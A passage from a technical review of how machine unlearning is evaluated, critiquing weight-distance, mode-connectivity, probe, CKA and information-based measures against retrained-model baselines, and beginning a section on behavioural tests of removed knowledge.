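|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 31.5 | 29.2% | 105.3 | 0.03% |
| Bad Teacher | 31.7 | 0.3% | 34.0 | 17.9% |
| UNSIR | 32.3 | 89.4% | 39.4 | 35.5% |
| Random Labels | 32.0 | 0% | 36.9 | 0% |
| SSD | 31.6 | 2.0% | 63.4 | 0% |
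| Loss-free SSD | 31.6 | 0% | 86.8 | 0% |

On ResNet-18, the distances from retraining differ by less than 3%, while accuracy on the removed person ranges from 0% to 89%. On the vision transformer, the model closest to retraining still recognises the removed person in 18% of photos, and the farthest almost never does. Fine-tuning also lowered the farthest model's accuracy on everyone else by about 23 points, so damage may explain some of its distance. SSD is a cleaner example because it lost only 2.4 points on the other people. It ended up nearly twice as far from retraining as Bad Teacher and never recognised the removed person.

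### Matching units before comparing

Matching each unit in one network with the most similar unit in the other can fix much of the ordering problem. Suppose a second small network has units (2.9, −1.1) and (1.1, 2.1). Its distance from the first network is about 5.1 in the order given, but 0.2 after we swap its units.

Ainsworth and colleagues offer three ways to find the ordering of units that aligns one large network with another. Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs the units that respond most alike. Weight matching needs no data and looks for the ordering that brings the two sets of weights closest together. The third method learns the ordering by training. It gave the best results but took far more computation.

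With two or more hidden layers, finding the closest ordering is NP-hard, because reordering one layer changes the best choice for its neighbours. Weight matching therefore improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, which usually takes seconds to minutes. It may miss the best ordering, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on the smallest distance possible through reordering.

Reordering also leaves other symmetries in place. In the small network, multiplying the first unit's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 turns (1, 2) into (10, 0.2). The output is unchanged, but the weights have moved by about 9.2, and no reordering will bring them back. Ainsworth and colleagues add that features can move between layers, and say that the importance of these other symmetries is unclear.

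Comparing whole populations of models is harder because every model's units must be put in the same order. The *Git Re-Basin* procedure for several models matches each one to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may be a poor model, because averaging networks with unmatched units usually destroys their accuracy. The paper instead matches and merges models in pairs.

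A developer could also exploit these symmetries. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) uses them as a privacy defence, moving a model's weights away from the original while keeping its predictions nearly the same. This makes it harder for someone who has both models to work out what was deleted. It also means a large distance from the original weights is no evidence of forgetting.

### The missing control

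Even perfect matching would leave the comparison biased. An unlearned model starts from the original model's weights, and Maheri and colleagues note that most approximate methods change them only slightly. A retrained model starts from its initial weights and goes through all of training. The distance between the unlearned and retrained models is therefore mostly the distance between the original and retrained models, whatever the unlearning method did.

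That could explain why the ResNet-18 distances are so similar. Suppose the original and retrained models are 31.5 apart, and an unlearning method moves the weights by 3. In a space with 11 million dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost exactly at right angles, so unless the method moves the weights towards the retrained model, the new distance is √(31.5² + 3²), or about 31.6. Moving them by 7 gives about 32.3. The original model, at 31.5, would have scored slightly better on this measure than the model produced by either move.

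To interpret these numbers, we need to know how far apart two retrained models are. If unlearned models had the same distribution as retrained ones, their typical distance from an independently retrained model would equal the typical distance between two retrained models, which is well above zero. Andreou and colleagues instead treat a smaller distance as better, with zero as the ideal. *SUPREME* doesn't report the distance between retrained models, although ten retrained models per person would give 45 pairs to measure without further training. Its retrained models share their original's seed, so we would have to compare those pairs with distances between unlearned and retrained models from different seeds.

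In *Unmerge*, retrained models were almost as far from each other (the control) as from the original model, even though the experiment removed a whole group of classes. Any evidence that an unlearning method had succeeded would have to fall within the small difference between those two distances.

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) report weight distances in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* that are hard to interpret for a similar reason. They removed one participant's data from image classifiers that ten participants had trained jointly, then divided the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights by the norm of the retrained weights. Their main text gives 0.032, but a comparison of five versions of the method gives 1.409 for the same version and between 1.406 and 1.413 for all five. On this scale, two unrelated sets of weights with equal norms would be √2,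 or about 1.414, apart. If the larger figure is right, the unlearned weights resemble the retrained ones hardly more than random numbers would, although the two models' predictions were nearly identical. Mahdavi and colleagues warn that weight distance can mislead in both directions and recommend comparing outputs.

Hayes and colleagues also object that nobody knows how small the distance should be. Triantafillou and colleagues mention comparing the distributions of unlearned and retrained weights instead, which accounts for randomness but requires much more computation.

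*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) defends distance measures by noting that many studies use them, including recent theoretical work. Some of that work concerns linear models, where the defence is reasonable because the models have no hidden units to reorder and retraining can have a single solution. The paper also uses distance to study how a model leaves its old solution, a separate question from whether it has reached the weights that retraining would give. For deep networks, a small distance is good evidence only if it is small enough to guarantee similar outputs, and few experiments come near that. Even then, it would not show which data the developer used, because weights alone cannot prove that particular data was left out of training.

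### Straight and curved paths between models

Mode connectivity is a different way to compare weights. It asks whether we can change one trained model gradually into another without passing through bad models on the way. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, the straight path between them is

φ(*t*) = (1 − *t*)θ₁ + *t*θ₂

where *t* runs from 0 to 1. At *t* = 0.5, every weight is the average of its two values. A curved path bends towards a third set of weights, θ₁₂:

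φ(*t*) = (1 − *t*)²θ₁ + 2*t*(1 − *t*)θ₁₂ + *t*²θ₂

The experimenter trains θ₁₂ to keep the loss low along the whole curve. A curved path is weaker evidence of similarity than a straight one because the experimenter searched for it.

The loss barrier measures how bad the models on a path become. For two models *A* and *B* with about the same loss *L*, Ainsworth and colleagues define it on the straight path as

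barrier = max *L*((1 − *t*)θ_A + *t*θ_B) − ½(*L*(θ_A) + *L*(θ_B))

with the maximum taken over all *t* from 0 to 1. A barrier of zero means that no model on the path is worse than the average of the two ends.

The network with two hidden units shows how a barrier arises. Suppose the correct answer is −*x*, so the network and its swapped copy both have zero loss. Halfway between them, both units have weights (2, 0.5), and the output for positive *x* is *x* + *x* = 2*x*. At *x* = 1, the output is 2 instead of −1, which gives a squared error of 9. The loss is highest at this midpoint, so the barrier is 9 even though the two original networks compute the same function. If we swap the units back before interpolating, the endpoints coincide and the barrier is zero.

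Two large networks trained independently usually have a high barrier between them, meaning that the loss rises sharply along the straight line between their weights. Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one ResNet to match those of another, trained independently on CIFAR-10, and found no remaining barrier. On ImageNet, matching greatly lowered the barrier but did not remove it, and they suspect that wider networks would do better. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect by a straight low-loss path, though ordinary training would probably not produce them.

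### Paths between unlearned models

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, applied these ideas to unlearning. A path between two unlearned models is good if, at every point, loss on the retain set is no higher than the weighted average of the losses at the two ends, and loss on the forget set is no lower, so that the forgotten material doesn't come back partway along.

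They used three language-model benchmarks (TOFU, MUSE and the cybersecurity part of WMDP) and three classification tasks, on photos, descriptions of drug interactions, and statements about pairs of images. They tested five methods on the language models: gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO), a simplified version of NPO called SimNPO, GradDiff and RMU. GradDiff raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of the forgotten material. They evaluated 16 evenly spaced models on each path.

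Many unlearned models were connected by smooth paths, but a smooth path is not evidence that unlearning worked. On MUSE, two NPO models with different seeds had a smooth path between them, with good forgetting and good general performance throughout, and so did two SimNPO models. But gradient ascent, GradDiff and RMU sometimes also produced badly unlearned models with smooth paths between them. On TOFU, the largest barrier on the forgetting scores fell from 18.1 for a 1-billion-parameter model unlearning 1% of the data to zero for an 8-billion-parameter model unlearning 10%, and Cheng and Amiri note that the smoother paths came with worse unlearning.

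The connectivity isn't surprising either, because both ends of each path came from the same original model. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) notes that a fine-tuned model often has a straight low-loss path back to its starting point. Two short unlearning runs from one original may stay connected for the same reason. Changing the training procedure for only one of the two runs raised the barrier more than changing the seed did. The largest barrier was 3.0 when only the seed differed, 8.8 when one run used a planned order of examples, and 8.1 when one run used a different kind of optimiser.

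The most useful result for judging removal comes from RMU on MUSE's news articles. Along one path, the scores for repeating the articles, answering questions about them, and answering questions about retained material barely changed, but the privacy leakage score ranged from +100 to −100. Both extremes mean severe leakage. A developer who looked only at the first three scores would have judged all these models equally good.

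A path that covers both extremes probably contains a model with a privacy score near the ideal of zero. A developer who searched the path could pick that model and report its score, even though nearby models leak heavily. Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, use this kind of search as an unlearning method. They train a curved path from the original model to a roughly unlearned one, then choose the best model along it. This may well produce a better model, but a good score is weaker evidence when the developer used it to choose the model. An auditor would want to test the chosen model on a measure that wasn't used to select it.

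Cheng and Amiri also tested models along the straight line from the original model to an unlearned one on MUSE. The ability to repeat passages word for word disappeared early on the line, and knowledge of their content disappeared later. They conclude that unlearning first suppresses the text and then removes the knowledge. But models on the line are averages of the two ends, and the unlearning run may never have passed through anything like them. Evaluating checkpoints saved during unlearning would be a more direct test.

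### Does a missing path mean a different mechanism?

Cheng and Amiri looked at straight paths between unlearned models and a retrained one on TOFU. Only models unlearned with NPO connected smoothly to the retrained one. With the other methods, forgetting scores did not change smoothly along the path, even when general performance at the two ends was similar. They conclude that most approximate methods work through different mechanisms from retraining.

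The inference comes from Lubana and colleagues, who call two models mechanistically similar if changes to the same features of the input leave both unaffected. For example, if one classifier recognises objects by shape and another by background, changing the background affects only the second. To create such a difference, they trained some ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 pictures with a small box whose position indicated the class, and others on pictures without the box. Curved paths connected the two kinds of model, but straight paths did not, even after the researchers matched the units.

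They claim that two models without a straight low-loss path between them must use different mechanisms "up to architectural symmetries". The qualification is needed because the small network and its swapped copy have no such path, yet they compute the same function and so share every mechanism. A missing path therefore implies different mechanisms only if no reordering, rescaling or other symmetry would open one. This is hard to establish because matching algorithms can miss the best ordering.

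Cheng and Amiri report no unit matching. How much this matters depends on which weights the retrained model started from, which they also don't state. If it started from new random weights, we should expect a barrier, and the barrier isn't evidence about unlearning. If it started from the same pretrained weights as the original model, as is usual on TOFU, the units in both models probably still correspond, and permutation is a less likely explanation.

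In either case, they report no path between two retrained models. If the forgetting scores were just as uneven on a path between models retrained with different seeds, the unevenness would be an ordinary effect of retraining and no reason to think that unlearning works differently.

TOFU's forget quality could also make a gradual change look abrupt, because it is a p-value and not the truth-ratio gap itself. If the retrained model at one end of the path is also the reference, its gap is zero and its p-value is 1. Suppose there are 400 questions and the gap grows steadily to 0.3 at the unlearned end. The p-value is then about 0.21 a quarter of the way along and 0.0002 at the halfway point, where a straight line between the ends would give about 0.5. This path would fail the smoothness condition on forget quality even though the gap grew at a constant rate.

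The positive result for NPO has a separate problem, because Cheng and Amiri treat a straight path as a sign that two models share a mechanism. The central result of Lubana and colleagues is that a missing path implies different mechanisms, and it doesn't follow that a path implies a shared one. A model that unlearning hardly changed might also connect smoothly to the retrained model, if the original does. Testing for a path between the original and retrained models would show whether it does.

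A better experiment would therefore compare the barrier between unlearned and retrained models with both the barrier between pairs of retrained models and the barrier between original and retrained models. It would match units first wherever the models started from different random weights, and it would measure the truth-ratio gap as well as the p-value. An unusually high barrier between unlearned and retrained models would then be evidence that they differ, though the difference could be damage from unlearning rather than a trace of the forgotten data. Retraining a small model on TOFU is quick, so the extra models would take very little compute.

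## Comparing internal representations

A network turns a photo into a prediction in steps, and each hidden layer passes a list of numbers to the next. That list is the model's representation of the photo at that layer. Researchers compare representations because a model's hidden layers may still encode something that no longer appears in its answers.

### How outputs can hide what a model still encodes

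The last hidden layer of an image classifier feeds an output layer, which calculates one score for each class. In ResNet-18 the last hidden layer has 512 units, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Many different sets of 512 activations therefore produce the same ten scores.

Suppose a small network has two units in its last hidden layer and outputs the first unit's value minus the second's. A retrained model represents a forgotten photo as (3, 1), and an unlearned model represents it as (8, 6). Both models output 2, but anyone who can read the hidden layer can tell them apart.

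Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that if some direction in the hidden layer has no effect on the output, an unlearned model can match a retrained model's outputs on every example and still represent the forget set differently. The proof doesn't show how often this happens.

An unlearning method can easily leave information about a class in the hidden layers, because the simplest way to stop a model from naming the class is to change the output layer. A developer who subtracts 1,000 from the score for "airplane" reduces accuracy on airplanes to zero without touching the hidden layers. Anyone who downloads the weights can then attach a new output layer that uses the remaining information. Someone who can only send queries to the model cannot do this, so hidden information matters most when a developer releases the weights or gives an auditor access to them.

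Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, found signs of this shortcut. They used each method twice to remove 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a ResNet-50, once allowing it to change every layer and once only the output layer. For many methods, the two versions had similar accuracy and representations. The second version keeps the original hidden layers, so these methods evidently changed those layers little even when allowed to.

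### Probes and the control they need

A probe is a small classifier that an evaluator trains on a model's representations while the model stays fixed. To test whether a model has forgotten airplanes, the evaluator replaces the model's output layer with a new one and trains it on all the images with their original labels. If the new layer recognises airplanes, the hidden layers still separate them from other classes.

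Probes often recover much of the information that a model's outputs no longer show. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) tested SCRUB, a method that trains a model to match the original model's predictions on the retain set and diverge from them on the forget set. In one experiment, output accuracy on the forgotten material was 0%, but a linear probe reached about 75%. After UNSIR, another unlearning method, output accuracy was 0.5% and probe accuracy was 85%.

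These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what the same probe recovers from a model that never saw the forgotten images. The probe itself learns from those images, so it can succeed on such a model too. A network trained on birds, ships and cars may have units that respond to sky, wings and metal surfaces, and a new output layer could combine them to pick out airplanes.

Yong and colleagues ran this control on CIFAR-10. Their probe recognised 98.2% of the forgotten images in the original model and 45.1% in a retrained one, while guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The probe's score for SCRUB, 46.0%, is almost the same as for retraining, though comparing it with chance would suggest that SCRUB had failed. Its score for SSD, 70.2%, is much better evidence that information about the class remains, because it is 25 points above retraining, or about 47% of the gap between the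 retrained and original models.

The control came from a single retrained model, so SCRUB's extra 0.9 points may be normal variation between seeds, while SSD's 25 points are less likely to be.

Probe strength also affects the result. Yong and colleagues trained their probe for only ten passes at a low learning rate. A longer run, or a probe with its own hidden layers, would probably recover more from every model, including the retrained one. If the probe reached 99% on all of them, an evaluator could not use it to distinguish them. An evaluator therefore needs the same probe settings for every model and a probe weak enough to leave a clear gap between the original and retrained models.

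A probe for airplanes, like forget accuracy, tests for the class rather than the influence of particular training photos. To test for that influence, the probe would have to distinguish the forgotten photos of airplanes from similar ones that the model never trained on. A model retrained without the forgotten photos has trained on neither kind, so the probe should do no better than chance on photos held out from its own training.

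### CKA and what it ignores

A probe looks for one kind of information, which the evaluator has to choose in advance. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares the overall arrangement of two models' representations. Let *X* be a table with one row for each image and one column for each unit in the first model, after subtracting each unit's average over the images. Let *Y* be the same kind of table for the second model. Linear CKA is

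CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ⟨*XX*ᵀ, *YY*ᵀ⟩ / (‖*XX*ᵀ‖ · ‖*YY*ᵀ‖)

Each entry of the table *XX*ᵀ measures how similar the first model's representations of two images are. The angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries in the two models' similarity tables. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional, and it falls towards 0 as they have less in common. If each model has only one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units.

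CKA uses only similarities between images, so a change that keeps those similarities in proportion does not affect it. Such changes include rotating all the representations together, multiplying every unit by the same number, and reordering the units, which is the main obstacle to comparing weights.

CKA changes when one direction is stretched more than another. Suppose a model with two units represents four photos as (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second model triples the first unit, giving (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The CKA between the two models is about 0.78. But if the second model's output layer has a third of the weight on the first unit, both models make exactly the same predictions. The two representations contain the same information, so a CKA below 1 doesn't by itself mean that two models encode different things.

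Because CKA subtracts the averages, it cannot detect a shift that is the same for every input being compared. If an unlearned model differs from a retrained one by adding 5 to both units for every forgotten photo, as in the earlier example, their CKA on the forget set is exactly 1. The proof by Yong and colleagues relies on this kind of shift, so CKA on the forget set alone can miss the difference that the proof describes.

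When the forget set is a whole class, such as airplanes, CKA on that set compares how two models arrange airplanes relative to other airplanes. It does not measure how well either model separates airplanes from birds, which a probe tests.

### Ten retrained models as the reference

Two models retrained with different seeds don't have a CKA of 1, so an evaluator needs to know how similar they usually are. Yong and colleagues measured this for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They removed all 5,000 training images of one class, retrained ten models with different seeds, and kept another retrained model as a control. Retraining the ten took just under an hour on a single GPU.

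They then tested seven unlearning methods. Five mainly target a model's outputs, while the two versions of POUR also target its representations. The table shows accuracy at the output, CKA with the retrained models in the last hidden layer, and the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class.

| Model | Accuracy, forgotten class | Accuracy, other classes | CKA, forget set | CKA, retain set | Probe, forgotten class |
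|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.580 | 0.916 | 98.2% |
| Held-out retrained | 0% | 98.7% | 0.800 | 0.926 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.0% |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.7% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 98.4% | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 0.630 | 0.891 | 70.2% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 84.3% | 0.443 | 0.750 | 49.4% |
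| UNSIR | 0% | 27.6% | 0.017 | 0.044 | 54.2% |

SCRUB and SSD both had zero accuracy on the forgotten class and did well on the others. But on the forget set, SSD's CKA similarity to a retrained model was 0.603, only slightly above the original model's 0.580, and SCRUB's was below the original's. By this measure, SCRUB moved the model's representations of the forgotten images further from those of a retrained model.

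Yong and colleagues used bootstrapping to decide whether such a gap exceeds normal variation. They drew ten models at random from their ten, allowing repeats, and used the pairs among them to calculate the range that retraining normally covers. They did this 10,000 times and counted how often the model under test fell outside the range. They labelled the result "detected" if this happened in at least 95% of the resamples, "no signature" if it happened in 5% or less, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

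The normal range for CKA on the forget set was about 0.777 to 0.836. The held-out retrained model fell outside this range in 0.09% of resamples, while the models from all seven unlearning methods fell outside it in every resample.

Yong and colleagues treat a model outside the range as inconsistent with retraining on that measure. If a model falls inside the range, they conclude only that it has shown no sign of inconsistency, which does not certify that it has forgotten anything or that it protects anyone's privacy. CKA's blind spots are one good reason for this caution.

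All 10,000 resamples draw on the same ten models, and a typical resample contains only six or seven different ones, so the ends of the range are uncertain. This hardly matters for SCRUB, whose CKA is 0.26 below the range, but it would matter for a method with a CKA of 0.77.

A larger concern is that all the retrained models in this experiment started from the same weights, which had been pretrained on CIFAR-100 for 30 passes. Models that start from different random weights may resemble each other less. The normal range would then extend lower, and some results that now count as mismatches might fall inside it.

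The outputs had not fully matched the retrained model's either. A membership inference attack scored 26.3% on the retrained model, but 40.2% on SCRUB, 4.9% on SSD and 4.2% on Amnesiac. Yong and colleagues present low scores as a sign of success, but a score far below the retrained model's is also a mismatch. Some of the failures they attribute to hidden layers might therefore have been visible in the outputs if the output test had used the retrained model's score as its target instead of zero.

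### Where the differences lie

CKA was one of several measures in the experiment. Another was the cosine between two shifts in the average representation of a set of images, one from the original model to the unlearned model and the other from the original model to the retrained model. A cosine of 1 means the shifts are in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are in opposite directions.

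On the forget set, the cosine was 0.956 for the held-out retrained model, 0.925 for SCRUB and 0.884 for SSD. On the retain set, it was 0.543 for the retrained model, −0.280 for SCRUB and −0.336 for SSD. SCRUB also moved the average representation of the retained images more than four times as far as retraining did. This looks more like a side effect of unlearning than a trace of the forgotten class.

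The two changes agree somewhat in direction simply because both start from the same original model. The cosine between them would be 0.5 even if the average representations in the original, unlearned and retrained models had equal lengths and were at right angles to one another. The range among retrained models is therefore a better baseline than zero. Unlike CKA, this measure also depends on the order of the units, so it makes sense here only because the models share a pretrained starting point and their units probably still correspond.

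Every unlearning method was "detected" on all six measures, except POUR-P, which was "inconclusive" on the two that used only the retain set. The held-out retrained model was also "inconclusive" on one measure, the direction of change on the forget set, where it fell outside the range in 18% of the resamples.

Yong and colleagues also argue that the remaining mismatch is concentrated along the direction in which retraining moves the forgotten class. They compared this direction with 100 random directions and with the directions that separate pairs of retrained models. The pattern was clear in the original model and both versions of POUR. For SCRUB and SSD, the mismatch along the retraining direction was not unusual compared with random directions, so the claim is weaker for them.

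The result also depends on which layer is compared. In the first three of the four blocks examined, even the original model had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one, and the methods differed clearly only in the last block. SVCCA, an older similarity measure, gave lower scores for pairs of retrained models in the later blocks, which made the unlearned models look more like retrained ones.

Yong and colleagues repeated the work on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and with a larger ResNet and a small vision transformer. On the harder datasets, CKA on the forget set again stayed well below the retrained reference. Each of these experiments used one retrained model, and they treat the results as qualitative. SCRUB sometimes failed even the simple output test. A ResNet-50 unlearned with SCRUB on CIFAR-100 still classified 68% of the forgotten images correctly.

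### One retrained model or several

In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) also used pairs of retrained models as a baseline. They removed one class from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers with five seeds, and compared each unlearned model with the original and the retrained models. Their own method calculates the part of each layer's weights that serves the forgotten class and subtracts a multiple of it. With the best multiple, it came closest to the retrained models on CKA.

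They chose that multiple using the tug-of-war score (ToW), which measures how closely a model's accuracy matches that of a retrained one. If *g* is the gap in accuracy on a set of images, ToW is

(1 − *g* on the forget set) × (1 − *g* on the retain set) × (1 − *g* on the test set)

A ToW of 1 means a perfect match with retraining. Kwon and colleagues also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how cleanly a clustering program could separate the forgotten images' representations from the others. Retrained CIFAR-10 models scored 0.410. Tuning the multiple raised ToW from 0.930 to 0.984 but moved the separation score from 0.379 to 0.611, so the outputs came closer to retraining while the representations, by this measure, moved further from it.

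Other studies do not measure how much retrained models differ from each other. Kim and colleagues compared each unlearned ImageNet model with one original and one retrained model, and found that all the methods left representations closer to the original's than to the retrained model's. Some methods, including gradient ascent, produced representations unlike either. This suggests that the methods changed too little or did too much damage, but unlearning starts from the original's weights, so the comparison needs the same control as weight distance. Kim and colleagues also treat a CKA of 1 with the retrained model as ideal, yet retrained models in the CIFAR-10 experiment averaged only about 0.8 with each other on the forget set.

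Using distance from the original model as the goal causes a different problem, because a large distance can mean that the method removed the target classes, changed the representations more than retraining would, or damaged the network. In *Erase at the Core*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) removed 100 ImageNet classes and measured CKA with the original model on the forget set, counting lower values as better. The retrained model scored 0.86 and their method scored 0.39, so their method moved the representations much further than retraining did. Training on random labels scored 0.03, but its accuracy on the retained training images had fallen below 10%.

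### The information difference index

*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) includes the retrained control in its score. The score uses the mutual information between a layer's representation *Z* of an image and a label *Y* that marks whether the image belongs to the forgotten class. Mutual information measures how much knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. If half the images belong to the forgotten class, the maximum is 1 bit.

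For each of the *L* layers, the evaluator subtracts the retrained model's mutual information from the unlearned model's, then adds up the differences:

ID(unlearned) = Σ (*I*(*Z*ᵤ; *Y*) − *I*(*Z*ᵣ; *Y*))

Here *Z*ᵤ and *Z*ᵣ are the same layer's representations in the unlearned and retrained models. The information difference index (IDI) divides this total by the same total for the original model:

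IDI = ID(unlearned) / ID(original)

An IDI of 0 means that the unlearned model has as much information about the class as the retrained model, and 1 means that it has as much as the original. A negative value means that it has less than the retrained model.

Suppose the mutual information in three successive layers is 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 bits in the original model, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 bits in the retrained one. The original model's total excess over the retrained one is 0.6 bits. An unlearned model with 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 bits has an excess of 0.2 bits, so its IDI is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

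Differences in separate layers can cancel in the IDI, so the paper goes too far when it interprets a value of 0 as complete removal of the information and indistinguishability from retraining. An unlearned model with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 bits would also have an IDI of 0, although its last layer holds more information about the class than the retrained model's. The index also measures only information about one label, so two models can carry equal amounts of it and still differ in many other ways.

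IDI also has the problem of relying on a single retrained model. If a second retrained model had 0.5, 0.62 and 0.64 bits, its IDI against the first would be 0.1. In their ImageNet experiment, Lee and colleagues' own method had an IDI of 0.051, far below the 0.4 or more of the other methods. But without a second retrained model, we can't tell whether 0.051 is within the ordinary variation between retrained models.

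Kim and colleagues point out that calculating the IDI requires training an extra classifier on the representations. The index is in effect a set of probes, one for each layer, scored against a retrained model. It can therefore disagree sharply with CKA. In the same ImageNet experiment, the model unlearned with COLA had a CKA of 0.89 with the original model, close to the retrained model's 0.86, but its IDI of 0.867 means that it still held most of the extra information about the forgotten classes.

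### Do the representations have to match?

Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, argue that unlearning can succeed without making a model's internal representations match those of a retrained model. They removed 3,000 training images from transformers trained on CIFAR-100 and compared the layers of the original, retrained and unlearned models using CKA, a measure of how similar two sets of representations are. The early layers were similar in all three, and most of the change was in the later ones. The unlearned models were not necessarily closer to the retrained model than the original had been, even when their outputs matched retraining well. For example, one method that combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set raised ToW, a measure of how well a model's accuracy matches retraining, from 0.670 to 0.975 on a small transformer.

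The experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that outputs can match without the internal representations matching more closely. It can't show that nothing remained in the hidden layers, because they defined success by accuracy and membership inference. They also don't report the CKA between two retrained models. Removing 3,000 images may change the representations so little that the original model is already about as similar to the retrained model as another retrained model would be. Unlearning could then hardly increase the similarity.

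Representations can also stay similar while behaviour changes. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examined six cases in models that process both images and text. In five of them, larger changes in behaviour went with lower CKA, but in the sixth the behaviour changed almost completely while CKA with the model before unlearning stayed at 0.95.

How much a mismatch in representations matters depends on what the developer promised. If the promise was (ε, δ)-unlearning with small ε and δ, a method fails when its unlearned models have representations that almost never occur among retrained models, even if the outputs match. But that definition requires more than removing the data's influence. Even with that influence gone, a model can differ from every retrained model because unlearning damaged it or led it to do the same task differently.

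The results on CIFAR-10 suggest that CKA often can't separate these explanations. The three methods with the highest CKA on the forget set were SSD and the two versions of POUR. The probe recovered the forgotten class from all three at least 25 points better than from the retrained model. POUR-P had the highest probe score of any unlearned model, at 83.4%. SCRUB had a lower CKA, but the probe recovered the class almost exactly as well from it as from the retrained model. A developer who used CKA to choose between POUR-P and SCRUB would have picked POUR-P, although the probe results favor SCRUB.

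This pattern makes sense if retraining and unlearning arrange the forgotten images differently. A retrained model was never trained to group airplanes together, so it may scatter them among the birds and ships they resemble. SCRUB could also scatter them, but differently, which would lower CKA without making the class easier to recover. POUR-P could preserve more of the similarities between individual airplanes while keeping them apart from everything else.

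A CKA score outside the retrained range is therefore good evidence that the models differ, but weak evidence that the unlearned model has kept information. The evidence is much stronger if a probe recovers more from the unlearned model than from several retrained ones. If the probe recovers the same amount from both, a different training path or general damage more plausibly explains the CKA score, at least for the information the probe was designed to find. The model could still encode the class in a form that a linear probe can't read. A relearning test, which measures how quickly the class returns with further training, might reveal it.

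## Testing for lost knowledge and capabilities through behaviour and relearning

A probe shows what someone can read from a model's hidden layers, but people who misuse a model ask it questions or train it further. A developer who wants a model to lose dangerous knowledge therefore has to test what others could get out of it in these ways. A match with retrained models doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because the retain set may teach it too.

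### Knowledge that outlasts its sources

Liu and colleagues deleted memorised passages and retrained models from scratch, but near-duplicates in the data helped the new models complete many of the passages. They also fine-tuned models on garbled versions of recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, such as part of a news article, creating up to 2,000 versions of each text. Some versions had random tokens in place of real ones, and others had letters switched between upper and lower case. Even a model with 500 million parameters completed one text word for word after fine-tuning on versions in which half the tokens were random.

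A developer could therefore delete every recognisable copy of a manual and still leave enough fragments for a model to reconstruct it. Standard wording is especially hard to remove because it tends to exist in many slightly different copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the first experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model and found that the memorised passages included many software licences and other boilerplate.

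Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the absence of a fact without referring to particular documents. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 and that every training text gave that year instead. If unlearning has removed the fact, nobody can tell from the weights which of the two years the texts gave. In symbols,

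*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where θ is the original model's weights, *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning, *Y* is the true answer, and *I* is mutual information. The weights may still vary with the seed, provided that the variation doesn't depend on the answer. If both years were equally likely and someone could guess the right one from the weights 75% of the time, the mutual information would be at least 0.19 bits out of a possible 1.

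This definition suits facts that nobody could work out from other facts, but not capabilities, because an ability such as writing code has no alternative answer to swap in. Deeb and Roger accept that their test, which splits a body of knowledge into independent facts, doesn't cover capabilities.

### Direct and rephrased questions

The simplest test is to ask the model about the material, but the result depends on how the evaluator scores the answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example from TOFU, a question about which language an invented author writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the expected answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of word overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Both drops suggest forgetting, but the model's reply still contained the correct language, "English."

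Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem but make it harder to know what score an ignorant model should get. WMDP's biology questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They therefore made two stricter tests. One drops the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and measures how probable the model finds each answer without showing it the other options, so it can't compare them.

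Rephrasing a question can reveal knowledge that asking it directly does not. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language often does not carry over to others. Evaluators can also put solved examples in the prompt, or use a program to search for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to answer.

Prompts containing solved examples don't reliably separate hidden knowledge from absent knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues compared models that had never trained on most of the relevant biology with models that had learned it and then undergone circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, the first group did better on the hazardous questions than the circuit-broken models. Someone relying on this test would have concluded that the circuit-broken models knew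 less, but further training later showed that they knew more.

### Relearning from a few examples

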